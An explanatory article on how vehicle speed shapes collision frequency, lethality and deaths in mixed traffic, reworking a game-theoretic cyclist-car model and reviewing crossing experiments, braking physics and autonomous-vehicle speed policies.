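# Vehicle speed, collisions and deaths in mixed traffic, and what they mean for autonomous vehicle design

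## How collisions and deaths can move in opposite directions

The number of people killed by vehicles on a road depends on how often vehicles hit people and how likely each collision is to be fatal. Road-safety researchers generally expect faster traffic to increase both, because a fast vehicle needs more room to stop and hits harder. But pedestrians and cyclists choose when to cross, and they may wait for a fast vehicle to pass but cross in front of a slow one. If they do, faster vehicles could hit fewer people.

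This matters for autonomous vehicles (AVs), in which software does all the driving and no human is ready to take over. Their makers have to pick a speed for mixed traffic, meaning roads that AVs share with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist and a car meeting at a crossing as a game in which each side decides whether to go or give way. In their simulations, faster cars had fewer collisions, but a larger share of those collisions were fatal. The number of deaths depends on the number of collisions multiplied by the share that are fatal, so higher speeds could raise or lower deaths depending on which of the two changes more.

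### The death rate as a product

death rate = collision rate × lethality

Lethality here means the chance that a collision kills the person struck. The collision rate is the number of collisions per encounter (one person and one vehicle reaching the same spot at about the same time) or per mile driven, and the death rate uses the same denominator. The death rate equals the collision rate times lethality, because deaths per encounter equal collisions per encounter times deaths per collision.

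Traffic researchers have long used a version with one more term. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes expected deaths as exposure × risk × consequence, where exposure is the amount of traffic or travel, risk is injuries per unit of exposure, and consequence is deaths per injury. Nilsson says speed affects both risk and consequence. A change in exposure can lower deaths without making any encounter safer. For example, if a fast road frightens people into never walking there, deaths per mile driven will fall.

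Suppose traffic speeds up, the collision rate goes from C₁ to C₂ and lethality goes from L₁ to L₂. Deaths rise when C₂ × L₂ is greater than C₁ × L₁, which is the same as

L₂ / L₁ > C₁ / C₂

Deaths rise while collisions fall whenever the number of deaths per collision rises by a larger factor than the number of collisions falls. The table below uses invented numbers, and each row covers the same number of encounters.

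| Invented case | Collisions | Lethality | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Fast traffic, people somewhat more careful | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Fast traffic, people much more careful | 16 | 50% | 8 |

Collisions are five times as lethal in the other two rows as in the top row, so they would have to fall from 100 to 20 to keep deaths level. Deaths therefore rise in the row with 40 collisions and fall in the row with 16.

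Lethality, the share of collisions that kill, cannot exceed 100%, so it can grow tenfold from 10% but only double from 50%. Collisions and deaths therefore have the most room to move in opposite directions at low speeds. At speeds where nearly every collision kills, deaths rise and fall with collisions.

Differences between age groups probably provide a real example of this pattern. *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates* (Onieva-García, Martínez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2016) used police records of 220,665 pedestrians in Spanish road crashes between 1993 and 2011 to split each age group's death rate into exposure, collision risk and lethality. Compared with children under 15, people aged 75 to 84 had 0.49 times the collision risk for a given exposure and 5.74 times the lethality. Multiplying these ratios shows that the older group died about 2.8 times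 as often per unit of exposure, although vehicles hit them about half as often.

The lethality figure comes directly from counts of deaths. The collision figure is less certain because nobody measured how much time each age group spent near traffic. The researchers inferred this exposure from the ages of blameless pedestrians hit by rule-breaking drivers, and estimated that the older group's was 4.1 times the children's. If the true ratio were half that, the two groups' collision risks would be about equal and the divergence would disappear.

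### A larger fatal share and a larger death toll

In both of the invented fast-traffic cases above, half of all collisions are fatal, compared with a tenth in slow traffic, but only one case has more deaths than slow traffic. This is because the number of deaths is the number of collisions multiplied by their lethality. Michieli and Badia call the death rate "much higher" at higher speeds and, within a few lines, also describe fewer accidents with "a greater share causing fatal injuries". The second claim could be true even if the first were false.

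In Shandong Province, China, road deaths more than halved between 2003 and 2011, even though the average recorded accident became deadlier. *Temporal and spatial trends in road traffic fatalities from 2001 to 2019* gives yearly figures for all road users. Recorded accidents fell from 49,414 to 13,375, while deaths per hundred accidents rose from 18 to 30. Deaths fell from 8,905 to 3,974 because accidents fell by a factor of about 3.7 while deaths per accident rose by a factor of about 1.6.

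Those figures don't isolate the effect of speed, and they also depend on what the police record. If officers stop recording minor crashes, the accident count falls and the fatal share rises even if nothing changes on the road. Deaths are less likely to go unrecorded, so where records are incomplete, the death rate is usually safer to compare than the accident rate or the fatal share.

### Travel speed and impact speed

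A vehicle's travel speed is its speed before anyone reacts to danger, and its impact speed is its speed at the moment of contact, after any braking. How deadly a collision is depends on impact speed, whereas a speed limit or software setting controls travel speed.

On 23 January 2026 a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, struck a child in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that the company told the regulator the child had minor injuries. Waymo says that, in its own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That figure is one company's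 calculation about one event, but it shows how much impact speeds can differ at the same travel speed.

The link between the two speeds follows from school physics. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at speed v when a danger appears, the brakes take hold after time t, and they then slow the vehicle at rate b.

During the reaction time the vehicle covers a distance v·t at full speed. Once the brakes bite, its speed u after a further distance x obeys u² = v² − 2bx. It has stopped when u is zero, which happens at x = v²/(2b). Adding the two parts gives

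stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2b)

Now put a person at distance d ahead when the danger appears. The reaction time uses up v·t of that distance and leaves d − v·t for braking. Substituting this for x gives

impact speed = √(v² − 2b(d − v·t))

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the vehicle stops before reaching the person. If v·t is at least d, the vehicle reaches the person before the driver can brake, so the formula no longer applies and impact speed equals travel speed.

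The Australian Academy of Science's *The physics of speeding cars* gives an example in which a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, and a child is 40 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, the car travels 25.0 metres before the driver brakes and 13.9 metres while braking, so it stops about a metre short of the child. At 65 km/h, it travels 27.1 metres before the driver brakes, which leaves only 12.9 metres for braking, and it hits the child at about 30 km/h. At 70 km/h, the impact speed is about 45 km/h.

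Five extra km/h of travel speed thus became 30 km/h at contact. By the same formula, impact speed rises much faster than travel speed whenever a vehicle only just fails to stop. For the car at 65 km/h, each further km/h of travel speed adds roughly four at contact. This is because a car loses most of its speed in the last few metres of braking, and the faster car hits the pedestrian before it can cover them. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV reports in *What is the correlation between collision speed (of cars) and pedestrian fatality* that a pedestrian's chances of survival are reasonably high at collision speeds below 30 km/h. A small increase in travel speed can therefore be the difference between no collision and one at the edge of that range.

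Reaction time matters as much. The Australian Academy of Science puts a distracted driver's reaction time at up to 3 seconds. At 60 km/h, that driver would travel 50 metres before braking and would hit the same child without having slowed.

Lower speeds can reduce deaths both by preventing collisions and by making others survivable. McLean, Anderson and colleagues (1994), in *Vehicle travel speeds and the incidence of fatal pedestrian collisions*, reconstructed 176 fatal pedestrian collisions in the Adelaide area and estimated that driving 5 km/h slower would have cut fatal collisions by 30%. In 10% of the cases, the collision would not have happened at all, so about two thirds of the reduction would have come from pedestrians whom the vehicle still hit, but at a speed they could survive.

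Because this method starts from past fatal collisions, it cannot account for any new collisions that would occur if slower traffic led more people to step into the road.

### How speed changes the number of collisions

For a single encounter, the collision rate is itself a product:

chance that the person steps out × chance that the vehicle does not give way × chance that late braking or dodging fails

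**Higher speeds may make people cross less often or more often.** A faster car at a given distance leaves less time to cross, which gives pedestrians more reason to wait. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of people crossing in front of automated trucks, reviews earlier work, some of which found this effect. But the effect can reverse when vehicles at different speeds are the same number of seconds away. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) reports an experiment in which people with the same time gap were more likely to cross in front of a faster vehicle. A plausible reason is that they judge partly by distance, and a four-second gap is 33 metres at 30 km/h but 67 metres at 60 km/h. Slow vehicles also encourage people to cross because, as Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*,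 pedestrians often take a low approach speed as a sign that the driver is yielding.

**Speed may change how often drivers yield.** In two studies, drivers yielded to pedestrians less often at higher speeds, although a driver who fears a serious crash has more reason to yield when driving fast. *Lowering speeds, adding signs could encourage yielding for pedestrians*, from the University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies, describes video of more than 3,300 crossings at 18 intersections, where vehicles above 25 mph were significantly less likely to yield than slower ones. *Driver Approach Speed and Its Impact on Driver Yielding to Pedestrian Behavior* reports a staged experiment in and near Boston. A pedestrian stepped into marked crosswalks at nine locations, up to 100 times at each, and researchers used a cone to mark the distance a driver would need to stop. According to the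 Safe Routes Partnership's summary, 75% of drivers yielded where the 85th percentile speed (the speed that 85% of drivers keep at or below) was 20 mph, and 17% yielded where it was 37 mph. Road width may explain some of that gap, because wide roads tend to be fast roads and only 9% of drivers yielded on the experiment's one four-lane road.

**Higher speed leaves less room to brake.** For a given reaction time, braking rate and available distance, travelling faster never makes it easier to stop.

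Some invented numbers show how the three can combine. Suppose that in slow traffic people step out in 40% of encounters, vehicles fail to give way in 25% of those, and late braking then fails 10% of the time. That makes one collision per hundred encounters. In fast traffic, suppose people step out in only 10% of encounters, but vehicles fail to give way in 80% of those and late braking then fails 25% of the time. The collision rate doubles to two per hundred, even though people step out a quarter as often. If they stepped out in only 4% of encounters, the rate would be 0.8 per hundred, lower than in slow traffic.

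Finding out which of these a real street resembles takes evidence as well as reasoning about pedestrians and braking, and different kinds of evidence hold different factors constant. Crossing experiments vary what pedestrians do but provide little information about braking, whereas crash reconstructions are informative about braking but not much about pedestrian behaviour. In traffic statistics, all the factors can change at once, including how many people walk there.

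### Speed as a design choice

Human drivers each choose their own speed. In *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025), who all work at Waymo, used sensors on the company's vehicles to measure the speed of oncoming traffic in Phoenix and San Francisco. They found that 33% to 49% of human drivers were speeding, depending on the type of road. The human drivers' speeds formed a bell curve around the average, while the AVs' speeds stopped near the limit because Waymo designs them to follow it.

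Other companies can choose differently. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* describes videos of Tesla's robotaxis going five or more miles per hour over the limit. Supporters say that matching the flow of traffic is safer. In the same article, Phil Koopman, an AV safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that robotaxis are not comparable to human speeders because tickets and jail do not deter a machine. Tesla also sells driver assistance in which speed is a setting, and Carrier Management (2025) reports that US regulators asked the company about a faster mode called "Mad Max". A human remains responsible for the driving, so the product is not an AV in the sense used here, but the setting shows how easy it is to change the speed of many cars.

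An AV's maker also writes the rule for when the vehicle gives way and has a large say in how quickly it reacts, so the maker partly controls two of the three terms in the collision rate. The third, whether people step out, will change as pedestrians and cyclists learn how the vehicles behave. The maker's choice of what to minimise therefore matters a good deal. If slow traffic produced 100 collisions and 10 deaths, and fast traffic produced 40 collisions and 20 deaths (invented figures), a company that judged its software by collisions alone would choose the fast setting, and twice as many people would die.

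## A game between a cyclist and a car that produces the pattern

A cyclist decides whether to cross based on what the driver seems likely to do, and the driver makes a similar judgment about the cyclist. Michieli and Badia used game theory, the mathematics of such interdependent choices, to work out both decisions together and calculate a collision rate. Their model is small enough to redo by hand, so readers can see which assumptions produce the result about speed.

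### Players, choices and payoffs

A cyclist reaches a zebra crossing as a car approaches. The cyclist can yield, cycle across, or dismount and walk across, and the car can go or stop. Under the traffic rules that Michieli and Badia assume, drivers must stop for people on foot but not for people riding, so a cyclist gains the right of way by dismounting. Both choose at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. Michieli and Badia describe this as the extreme case, when neither will have another chance to act.

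The car is autonomous with probability p and human-driven with probability 1 − p. The paper introduces the model as a Bayesian game, which is a game where a player is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. When Michieli and Badia solve it, however, they assume that the cyclist can tell the two kinds of car apart, because AVs will probably look different. The model therefore splits into two games, one against an AV and one against a human driver.

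Each outcome has a payoff for each side, a number for how good or bad that side finds it. These are the payoffs for a human-driven car at medium speed, with the cyclist's first and the driver's second:

| | Driver goes | Driver stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist yields | 8, 15 | 6, 1 |
| Cyclist cycles | −500, −200 | 20, 7 |
| Cyclist walks | −400, −400 | 15, about 7 |

The driver's payoff of 15 is inferred from the equilibrium probabilities that Michieli and Badia publish, because they describe this outcome only as the best one for a human driver. In a collision, the cyclist loses less and the driver loses more if the cyclist was walking rather than riding, because a walking cyclist is in the right.

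Leaving walking aside, both sides rank the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: going while the other waits, waiting while the other goes, both waiting, and colliding. Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, call a game with this ranking Leader. They contrast it with the better-known Chicken, in which each player prefers both waiting to being the only one who waits. They think Leader fits most real traffic, because road users who both wait lose time and have to negotiate again.

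Michieli and Badia give an AV different payoffs. It gets −300 for hitting a cyclist who is riding and −500 for hitting one who is walking, on the grounds that society accepts a machine's error less readily than a person's. If the cyclist yields, the AV gets 10 for stopping and about 7 for going, because its makers have designed it to avoid risk. Stopping is also better if the cyclist crosses, so the AV always stops. A cyclist who knows this always rides across, because riding gives 20, walking 15 and yielding 3.

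### Finding the mixed equilibrium

Against a human driver, the best choice depends on what the other side does. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own. Two equilibria in this game involve no chance. In one, the cyclist always yields and the driver always goes. In the other, the cyclist always cycles and the driver always stops. Neither produces collisions, so Michieli and Badia, who wanted an accident rate, used the mixed equilibrium, in which each side goes or gives way with a fixed probability.

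A player has a reason to mix two options only if both are equally good. Each side's probabilities must therefore make the *other* side indifferent. Let g be the probability that the driver goes. The cyclist's average payoffs are

cycling: −500g + 20(1 − g)

yielding: 8g + 6(1 − g)

These are equal when 14(1 − g) = 508g, so g = 14/522 = 7/261, or about 2.7%.

Now let c be the probability that the cyclist cycles. The driver's average payoffs are

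going: −200c + 15(1 − c)

stopping: 7c + 1(1 − c)

These are equal when 14(1 − c) = 207c, so c = 14/221, or about 6.3%. Both probabilities match the published ones.

The cyclist never walks in equilibrium, because cycling three times in four and otherwise yielding gives a better average payoff whether the driver goes or stops. That mix averages −373 if the driver goes and 16.5 if the driver stops, while walking gives −400 and 15.

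A collision happens when the cyclist cycles and the driver goes. The two choose independently, so the collision rate is

14/221 × 7/261 = 98/57,681

or about 1.7 collisions per 1,000 encounters. In 91% of encounters both sides wait. The cyclist rides past a stopped car in about 6%, and the driver passes a waiting cyclist in about 2.5%.

These figures are not realistic estimates for a real street. They imply that a cyclist who met two human-driven cars a day in this situation would have a collision roughly every ten months. The rate is high because the penalties are small compared with the benefits of going first. A driver with these payoffs gains by going whenever the chance of hitting the cyclist is below 6.3%. Michieli and Badia say that they chose the payoffs to penalise collisions heavily without overvaluing an everyday crossing, and that other payoffs would give other probabilities.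 The model can at most indicate whether collisions rise or fall when something changes.

### The result at three speeds

Michieli and Badia simulated 100 million encounters while varying the share of AVs, then repeated this for a slower and a faster vehicle. Collisions fell as the share of AVs rose, which follows from the assumption that AVs never hit anyone. The simulation draws each side's choice from the equilibrium probabilities, so over enough encounters it reproduces the product calculated above and provides no separate evidence about how people behave.

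The model represents a change of speed by changing the payoffs. A faster car, for example, lowers the cyclist's payoffs because an accident would be more serious. The paper gives the direction of these changes but not the new values. It suggests about 30 km/h, 45 km/h and 70 km/h as illustrations of low, medium and high speed. The lethality figures for these speeds, about 10%, 50% and more than 99%, come from a World Health Organization report, and newer estimates are lower. The model also leaves out braking once a driver has decided to go, so it treats travel speed as impact speed.

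They attribute the larger number of collisions at lower speeds to people crossing more often when the risk is smaller. The game produces this fall in collisions as speed rises, but the larger fatal share at high speed comes from the lethality figure they put in. That share would be the same whatever the cyclist and driver did.

Their separate claim of a much higher death rate may refer to deaths per crossing, since the caption of their fatality graph includes the phrase "one crossing action". Whether deaths per crossing rise with speed depends on how much the payoffs change.

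Michieli and Badia tested the model's sensitivity by adding random noise to the payoffs, and report that the general trend survived. This is expected, because in the model's equations collisions become rarer whenever both sides dislike them more, whatever the exact numbers. The test does not cover the possibility that people fail to play the equilibrium. Michieli and Badia also say that their payoffs need support from real data, which they name as future work.

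### Whether deaths rise or fall

The figures under this heading are calculations from the paper's payoffs, not results that Michieli and Badia report. Let D be the cyclist's penalty for a collision (500 at medium speed) and E the driver's (200), and leave every other payoff alone. Repeating the steps above gives

driver goes: 14/(22 + D)

cyclist cycles: 14/(21 + E)

collisions per encounter: 196/((22 + D)(21 + E))

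Suppose a collision at 70 km/h is twice as bad for both sides as one at 45 km/h. Then D is 1,000 and E is 400, and collisions fall by about 73%, from 1.70 to 0.46 per 1,000 encounters. Lethality nearly doubles, from 50% to 99%, but deaths still fall by 47% because there are so many fewer collisions.

Deaths rise from one speed to the next only if lethality grows by a larger factor than the product (22 + D)(21 + E) does. When the penalties D and E are large, this product is close to D × E. Each side's penalty makes the other side more careful, so raising both penalties makes both sides more careful, and each change reduces collisions.

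The outcome depends on how the penalties grow with speed, as three versions of the model show. In all three, D is 500 and E is 200 at medium speed. Each cell lists collisions, then deaths, per 10,000 encounters with human drivers.

| How penalties change with speed | Low speed (10% lethal) | Medium speed (50%) | High speed (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double at each step | 60; 6.0 | 17; 8.5 | 4.6; 4.5 |
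| Both are proportional to lethality | 263; 26 | 17; 8.5 | 4.6; 4.6 |
| Only the cyclist's is proportional to lethality | 73; 7.3 | 17; 8.5 | 8.8; 8.7 |

In all three versions, collisions fall with speed and lethality rises by the same amount. But deaths rise and then fall when both penalties double, fall throughout when both penalties are proportional to lethality, and rise slightly when only the cyclist's penalty is proportional to lethality. Fewer collisions and a larger fatal share at higher speeds are therefore consistent with either more or fewer deaths.

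Making both penalties proportional to lethality assumes that each side judges a collision by its chance of death. This is perhaps the most natural assumption for a model of fatal risk, and it leads to fewer deaths at higher speeds, because the number of collisions is roughly inversely proportional to the square of lethality, while deaths per collision rise only in proportion to it. This doesn't hold when lethality is below about 3%, because the penalties are too small to outweigh the other payoffs.

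The penalties could reasonably grow more slowly than the chance of death. A cyclist who survives may still have a broken pelvis, and a driver who badly injures someone may face a court case and years of guilt. Someone who considers these outcomes already fears a collision at 45 km/h, so the penalty need not double when the chance of death does. With these payoffs, deaths rise between 45 and 70 km/h if both penalties grow by less than about 44%. People might also fail to notice how much more dangerous the faster car is, which would have the same effect.

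The model can therefore predict more deaths at higher speeds, but only with an assumption about payoffs that Michieli and Badia do not state. Testing this assumption would require measuring how much more careful drivers and cyclists become as speed rises.

### Whose danger makes the cyclist careful

The cyclist cycles in a fraction 14/(21 + E) of encounters, which does not depend on the cyclist's own penalty, D. If D doubles and E stays the same, the cyclist still cycles in 6.3% of encounters, but the driver goes in 1.4% instead of 2.7%.

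This follows from the indifference condition. If a collision becomes worse for the cyclist, the cyclist stays indifferent only if drivers go less often, so drivers are more careful in equilibrium. The cyclist's probability keeps the driver indifferent, so it changes only when the driver's payoffs do.

That conflicts with Michieli and Badia's explanation that people cross less in front of fast cars because the risk to them is greater. In their equilibrium, cyclists do cross less if E rises with speed, but this is because a collision is then worse for the *driver*. A driver who minds collisions more would stop every time unless cyclists rarely crossed.

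George Tsebelis used the same logic to argue that heavier penalties do not make drivers break the law less, as Kim and Kim (1997) describe in *A system dynamics model for a mixed-strategy game between police and driver*. If drivers and police are in a mixed equilibrium, a heavier fine changes how often the police need to enforce the law but not how often drivers offend. *Speed enforcement in Norway* (2015) tried to test such arguments using changes in speeding and in the risk of getting caught. It reports that a rigorous test is difficult, partly because some of the variables are unreliably measured and partly because offending and enforcement affect each other.

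Laboratory games offer a cleaner test, and people in them do respond to their own payoffs. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) discusses an experiment by Jack Ochs in which one player wanted to match the other's choice and the other wanted to avoid a match. Ochs set the first player's reward for one of the two matches at 1, 4 or 9 units. In equilibrium, changing this reward should change only the opponent's probabilities, so the first player should pick the corresponding option half the time in every version. But players picked it more often when the reward was larger. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* reports that in games people played only once, changing a payoff often changed their behavior dramatically even when the equilibrium prediction stayed the same.

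Goeree and colleagues explain such behaviour with a quantal response equilibrium, in which people choose better options more often but not every time. On its own, this model overstated how strongly the players in Ochs's games reacted to their own rewards, but it fit better when it also included risk aversion. If people played the crossing game this way, a cyclist's own danger would directly reduce the chance of cycling. Michieli and Badia's explanation may therefore describe people better than the equilibrium they calculated. The size of the effect would then depend on how strongly people respond to danger, which can't be worked out from the 2018 payoffs.

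Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, tested mixed equilibria on a crossing task. They linked a driving simulator to a room-sized pedestrian simulator and had each of 32 pairs of people meet 40 times, at crossings with and without zebra markings. They varied the time gap and asked both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

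Kalantari and colleagues fitted several models to each pair's choices. Two models that used mixed equilibria did poorly. The best model kept the payoffs the researchers had designed for one of these, but replaced the equilibrium with a model of gradual deliberation. Its typical error was 70% lower than the baseline equilibrium model's at marked crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. A simple statistical model with no game in it, using only the time gap, the pedestrian's waiting time and the type of crossing, also beat both equilibrium models.

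They say part of the problem is that a player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend only on the opponent's payoffs. This is also why D disappears from the cyclist's formula. Their payoffs differ from Michieli and Badia's, and the experiment does not test the effect of speed because they told all drivers to keep to the same 30 mph limit. It is still evidence against using a mixed equilibrium to predict who crosses.

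### Collisions and the choice of equilibrium

Both the cyclist and the driver do worse in the mixed equilibrium than they would under any settled custom about who goes first, which would also prevent every collision. In the mixed equilibrium, the cyclist's average payoff is about 6.1 and the driver's is about 1.4. They would get 8 and 15 if the cyclist always yielded and the driver always went, or 20 and 7 if the cyclist always went and the driver always stopped.

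The mixed equilibrium is fragile too. One can read the driver's 2.7% as the share of drivers who go, which is more believable than drivers choosing at random at each crossing. If that share dips to 2%, cyclists do better by riding across than by yielding. More of them then ride, which gives more drivers a reason to stop, until cyclists always ride and drivers always stop. If the share rises to 4%, the process runs the other way, and cyclists end up always waiting. People who learn from experience would probably drift towards one custom or the other.

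This seems to have happened in Norway. In *Zebra crossing game* (2017), Torkel Bjørnskau analysed crossings where the law requires cyclists to give way to cars and drivers to give way to pedestrians. Michieli and Badia's model took the cyclist's three options from this study. Under the law, the cyclist should either wait while the driver goes or walk while the driver yields. In the solution to Bjørnskau's game, the cyclist instead rides across and the driver yields. Observations at three zebra crossings were closer to this solution than to the law. Bjørnskau concludes that game theory can be valuable for understanding how road users interact.

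That success does not support the 2018 model's result about speed, because the cyclist in Bjørnskau's game moves first and the driver responds. If the cyclist moves first with Michieli and Badia's payoffs, the outcome is the same as in Norway. A driver who sees the cyclist already riding across gets 7 for stopping and −200 for a collision, so the driver stops. The cyclist can foresee this and rides across for a payoff of 20. No collisions occur at any speed, as long as the driver can stop and prefers stopping to hitting someone.

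The 2018 model produces collisions only because both sides choose at the same moment, each without knowing the other's choice, and because Michieli and Badia selected the one equilibrium in which both sometimes go. Many real collisions have other causes, such as a driver looking at a phone or a parked van hiding the cyclist. Michieli and Badia mention absent-minded drivers when they explain why cyclists are more careful around human drivers than around AVs, but the driver in their calculation goes deliberately, with full knowledge of the game. A cyclist's caution might still reduce collisions with inattentive drivers, but estimating by how much would require a model of inattention that accounts for reaction times and braking distances, which this game leaves out.

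### The autonomous car in the model

The AV always stops, so its speed does not affect the collision rate. With a share p of AVs, collisions per encounter are (1 − p) × 196/((22 + D)(21 + E)), so the lines for the three speeds all meet at zero when every car is autonomous. Speed affects collisions only through the human-driven cars, so a company cannot use this result directly to decide how fast its AVs should travel, even if every other assumption holds.

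In the model, a car that chooses to stop always stops in time. A real AV may brake and still hit someone, as the Waymo taxi in Santa Monica did, and its travel speed then matters. Michieli and Badia plan to relax the assumption that AVs always yield. Their paper also includes a separate timing model that accounts for distance and deceleration, and a version of the cyclist game in which fines for crossing lead the cyclist to wait.

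Even the finding that more AVs mean fewer collisions depends on cyclists recognising them. If cyclists cannot tell AVs from human-driven cars, and the medium-speed payoffs still apply, cycling becomes more attractive because some of the cars are certain to stop. Human drivers then have to go more often to keep cyclists indifferent. Collisions in the mixed equilibrium rise from 1.7 per 1,000 encounters with no AVs to about 2.0 when 90% of cars are autonomous. They disappear only when AVs make up more than about 97% of cars, because cycling is then worthwhile whatever human drivers do. Human drivers seem unlikely to become more aggressive for this reason, but the result comes from the same indifference condition as the speed effect.

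The prediction that people will walk or ride out in front of AVs requires only that they are sure the vehicle will stop and would rather go first. It does not depend on a mixed equilibrium. Bjørnskau and colleagues looked for this behaviour around driverless shuttle buses in the Norwegian cities of Kongsberg and Oslo by interviewing pedestrians and cyclists in the street as they became used to the vehicles. The shuttles travelled at no more than about 20 km/h, and they were not fully autonomous because they carried a safety steward.

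Most people said they gave way to the shuttles, and pedestrians in Kongsberg showed no general tendency to become bolder. In Oslo, however, the proportion of cyclists who said they never yielded to the shuttle rose from 3% to 30% between June and September 2019, and more cyclists said they crossed in front because they knew it would stop. Only 32 cyclists answered these questions in June and 94 in September, and people may say they yield more often than they do.

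Bjørnskau and colleagues conclude that the game-theoretic prediction has limited support. One reason may be that 15% to 25% of respondents were still unsure whether the shuttle would stop, and video recordings showed that it often failed to yield when the rules required it to. The game's payoffs may also be wrong for some places. In a pedestrian street, stepping slightly to one side takes almost no effort, so people may care about avoiding a collision or a standoff but not about who goes first. If people are cautious mainly because they are unsure what the shuttle will do, they may become bolder as AVs get better at stopping.

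## Whether people cross less in front of faster vehicles

Faster vehicles take longer to stop, so they are likely to have fewer collisions only if people step out in front of them much less often. In Michieli and Badia's cyclist game, that caution came from the payoffs they chose. In their separate timing model, a pedestrian decides whether to cross based on the car's distance and speed. Other researchers have studied this decision in experiments.

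### A pedestrian who works out the timing

Michieli and Badia model a pedestrian who wants to cross a single lane, away from any zebra crossing, as a car approaches. They assume a lane width of 3.75 metres and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, so the crossing time, tₐ, is about 2.67 seconds. The pedestrian decides first, and the car then keeps going or brakes.

A car at distance d that keeps its speed v arrives after

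t = d/v

If it brakes at a constant rate b instead, it arrives after

t′ = (v − √(v² − 2bd))/b

If the quantity under the root is negative, the car stops before reaching the pedestrian. The outcome depends on how tₐ compares with these two arrival times:

- If tₐ is less than t, the pedestrian crosses and the car keeps going.
- If tₐ is between t and t′, the pedestrian crosses and the car brakes.
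- If tₐ is more than t′, the pedestrian stays out.

Michieli and Badia place the car at a random distance between 10 and 50 metres and assume that an AV brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. In the time tₐ that the pedestrian takes to cross, the braking car covers v·tₐ − ½b·tₐ² metres, so the pedestrian crosses if the car is farther away than that. At 30 km/h this distance is 22.2 − 8.9 = 13.3 metres, so the pedestrian crosses at about 92% of the distances between 10 and 50 metres. The table gives the same calculation at three fixed speeds.

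| AV's speed | Shortest distance at which the pedestrian crosses | Crosses, car keeps going | Crosses, car brakes | Crosses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 13.3 m | 69% | 22% | 92% |
| 50 km/h | 28.2 m | 32% | 22% | 55% |
| 70 km/h | 43.0 m | 0% | 17% | 17% |

The effect is weaker if the pedestrian expects harder braking. At 7 metres per second squared, which is closer to an emergency stop, the totals would be 100%, 91% and 58%.

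Michieli and Badia used the model to compare AVs with human drivers, and found that pedestrians crossed more often in front of AVs. But they gave the AVs an average speed of 30 km/h, and the human drivers an average speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. At exactly those speeds, the pedestrian crosses in front of the AV at 92% of distances and in front of the human driver at 37%. Speed accounts for 37 of the 55 percentage points of difference and reaction time for the other 18, so about two thirds of the apparent effect of automation comes from assuming that AVs drive more slowly.

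They also estimated how often crossings would end in an accident if drivers' reaction times varied. They set the reaction time at 0.8 seconds plus a random delay averaging 0.2 seconds. The driver reacted more slowly than the pedestrian had assumed in about 3% of encounters, and 0.036% of encounters, or about one in 2,800, ended in an accident.

Both figures follow from assuming that the pedestrian expects a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. The same calculation gives an equal accident rate at every speed from about 16 to nearly 70 km/h. A slow driver hits a pedestrian only if the car was at most 1.7 metres beyond the shortest distance the pedestrian would accept. This 1.7-metre margin depends on braking and reaction time but not on the car's speed. The pedestrian crosses half as often in front of a human driver at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h, but accidents are equally common. They are more severe at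 50 km/h because the driver has braked for less than 1.2 seconds and lost at most 11 km/h.

In this model, the crossings that higher speed prevents would have been safe at the lower speed, so fewer crossings do not necessarily mean fewer collisions.

### Fixed distances and fixed time gaps

In the timing model, speed affects a pedestrian's decision to cross only because a faster car at the same distance arrives sooner. From 40 metres away, a car takes 4.8 seconds to arrive at 30 km/h and 2.1 seconds at 70 km/h.

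If the time gap is fixed instead, almost all of the effect disappears. If the car keeps going, the pedestrian crosses whenever the gap is longer than 2.67 seconds, whatever the car's speed. A small effect remains if the pedestrian counts on the car braking, because the same braking delays a fast car's arrival less. The shortest acceptable gap is then 1.6 seconds at 30 km/h, 2.0 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.2 seconds at 70 km/h.

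The relevant comparison depends on the street. If 360 cars pass in an hour, one passes every ten seconds on average, whether they travel at 30 or 70 km/h. The faster cars are farther apart, but the time gaps for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb are similar. Comparing speeds at a fixed distance makes more sense where a bend or a parked van hides each car until it is 40 metres away.

### A pedestrian who does not look

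Some people step out without checking the traffic. Suppose that the car doesn't brake either, so that neither side reacts. A pedestrian walking at speed s takes w/s seconds to cross the path of a car of width w. A car of length l takes l/v seconds to pass the pedestrian's line. They collide if these two intervals overlap, so the expected number of conflicts per crossing is

flow × (w/s + l/v)

where flow is the number of cars per second. The figures below are a calculation for a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and 360 cars an hour.

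| Conflicts per 100 crossings | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hits the pedestrian | 12.9 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Pedestrian walks into the side of the car | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Total | 18.3 | 16.1 | 15.2 |

The total number of collisions falls by 17% as speed rises from 30 to 70 km/h, but only because a faster car spends less time beside the pedestrian. The number of people hit by the front of a car stays the same.

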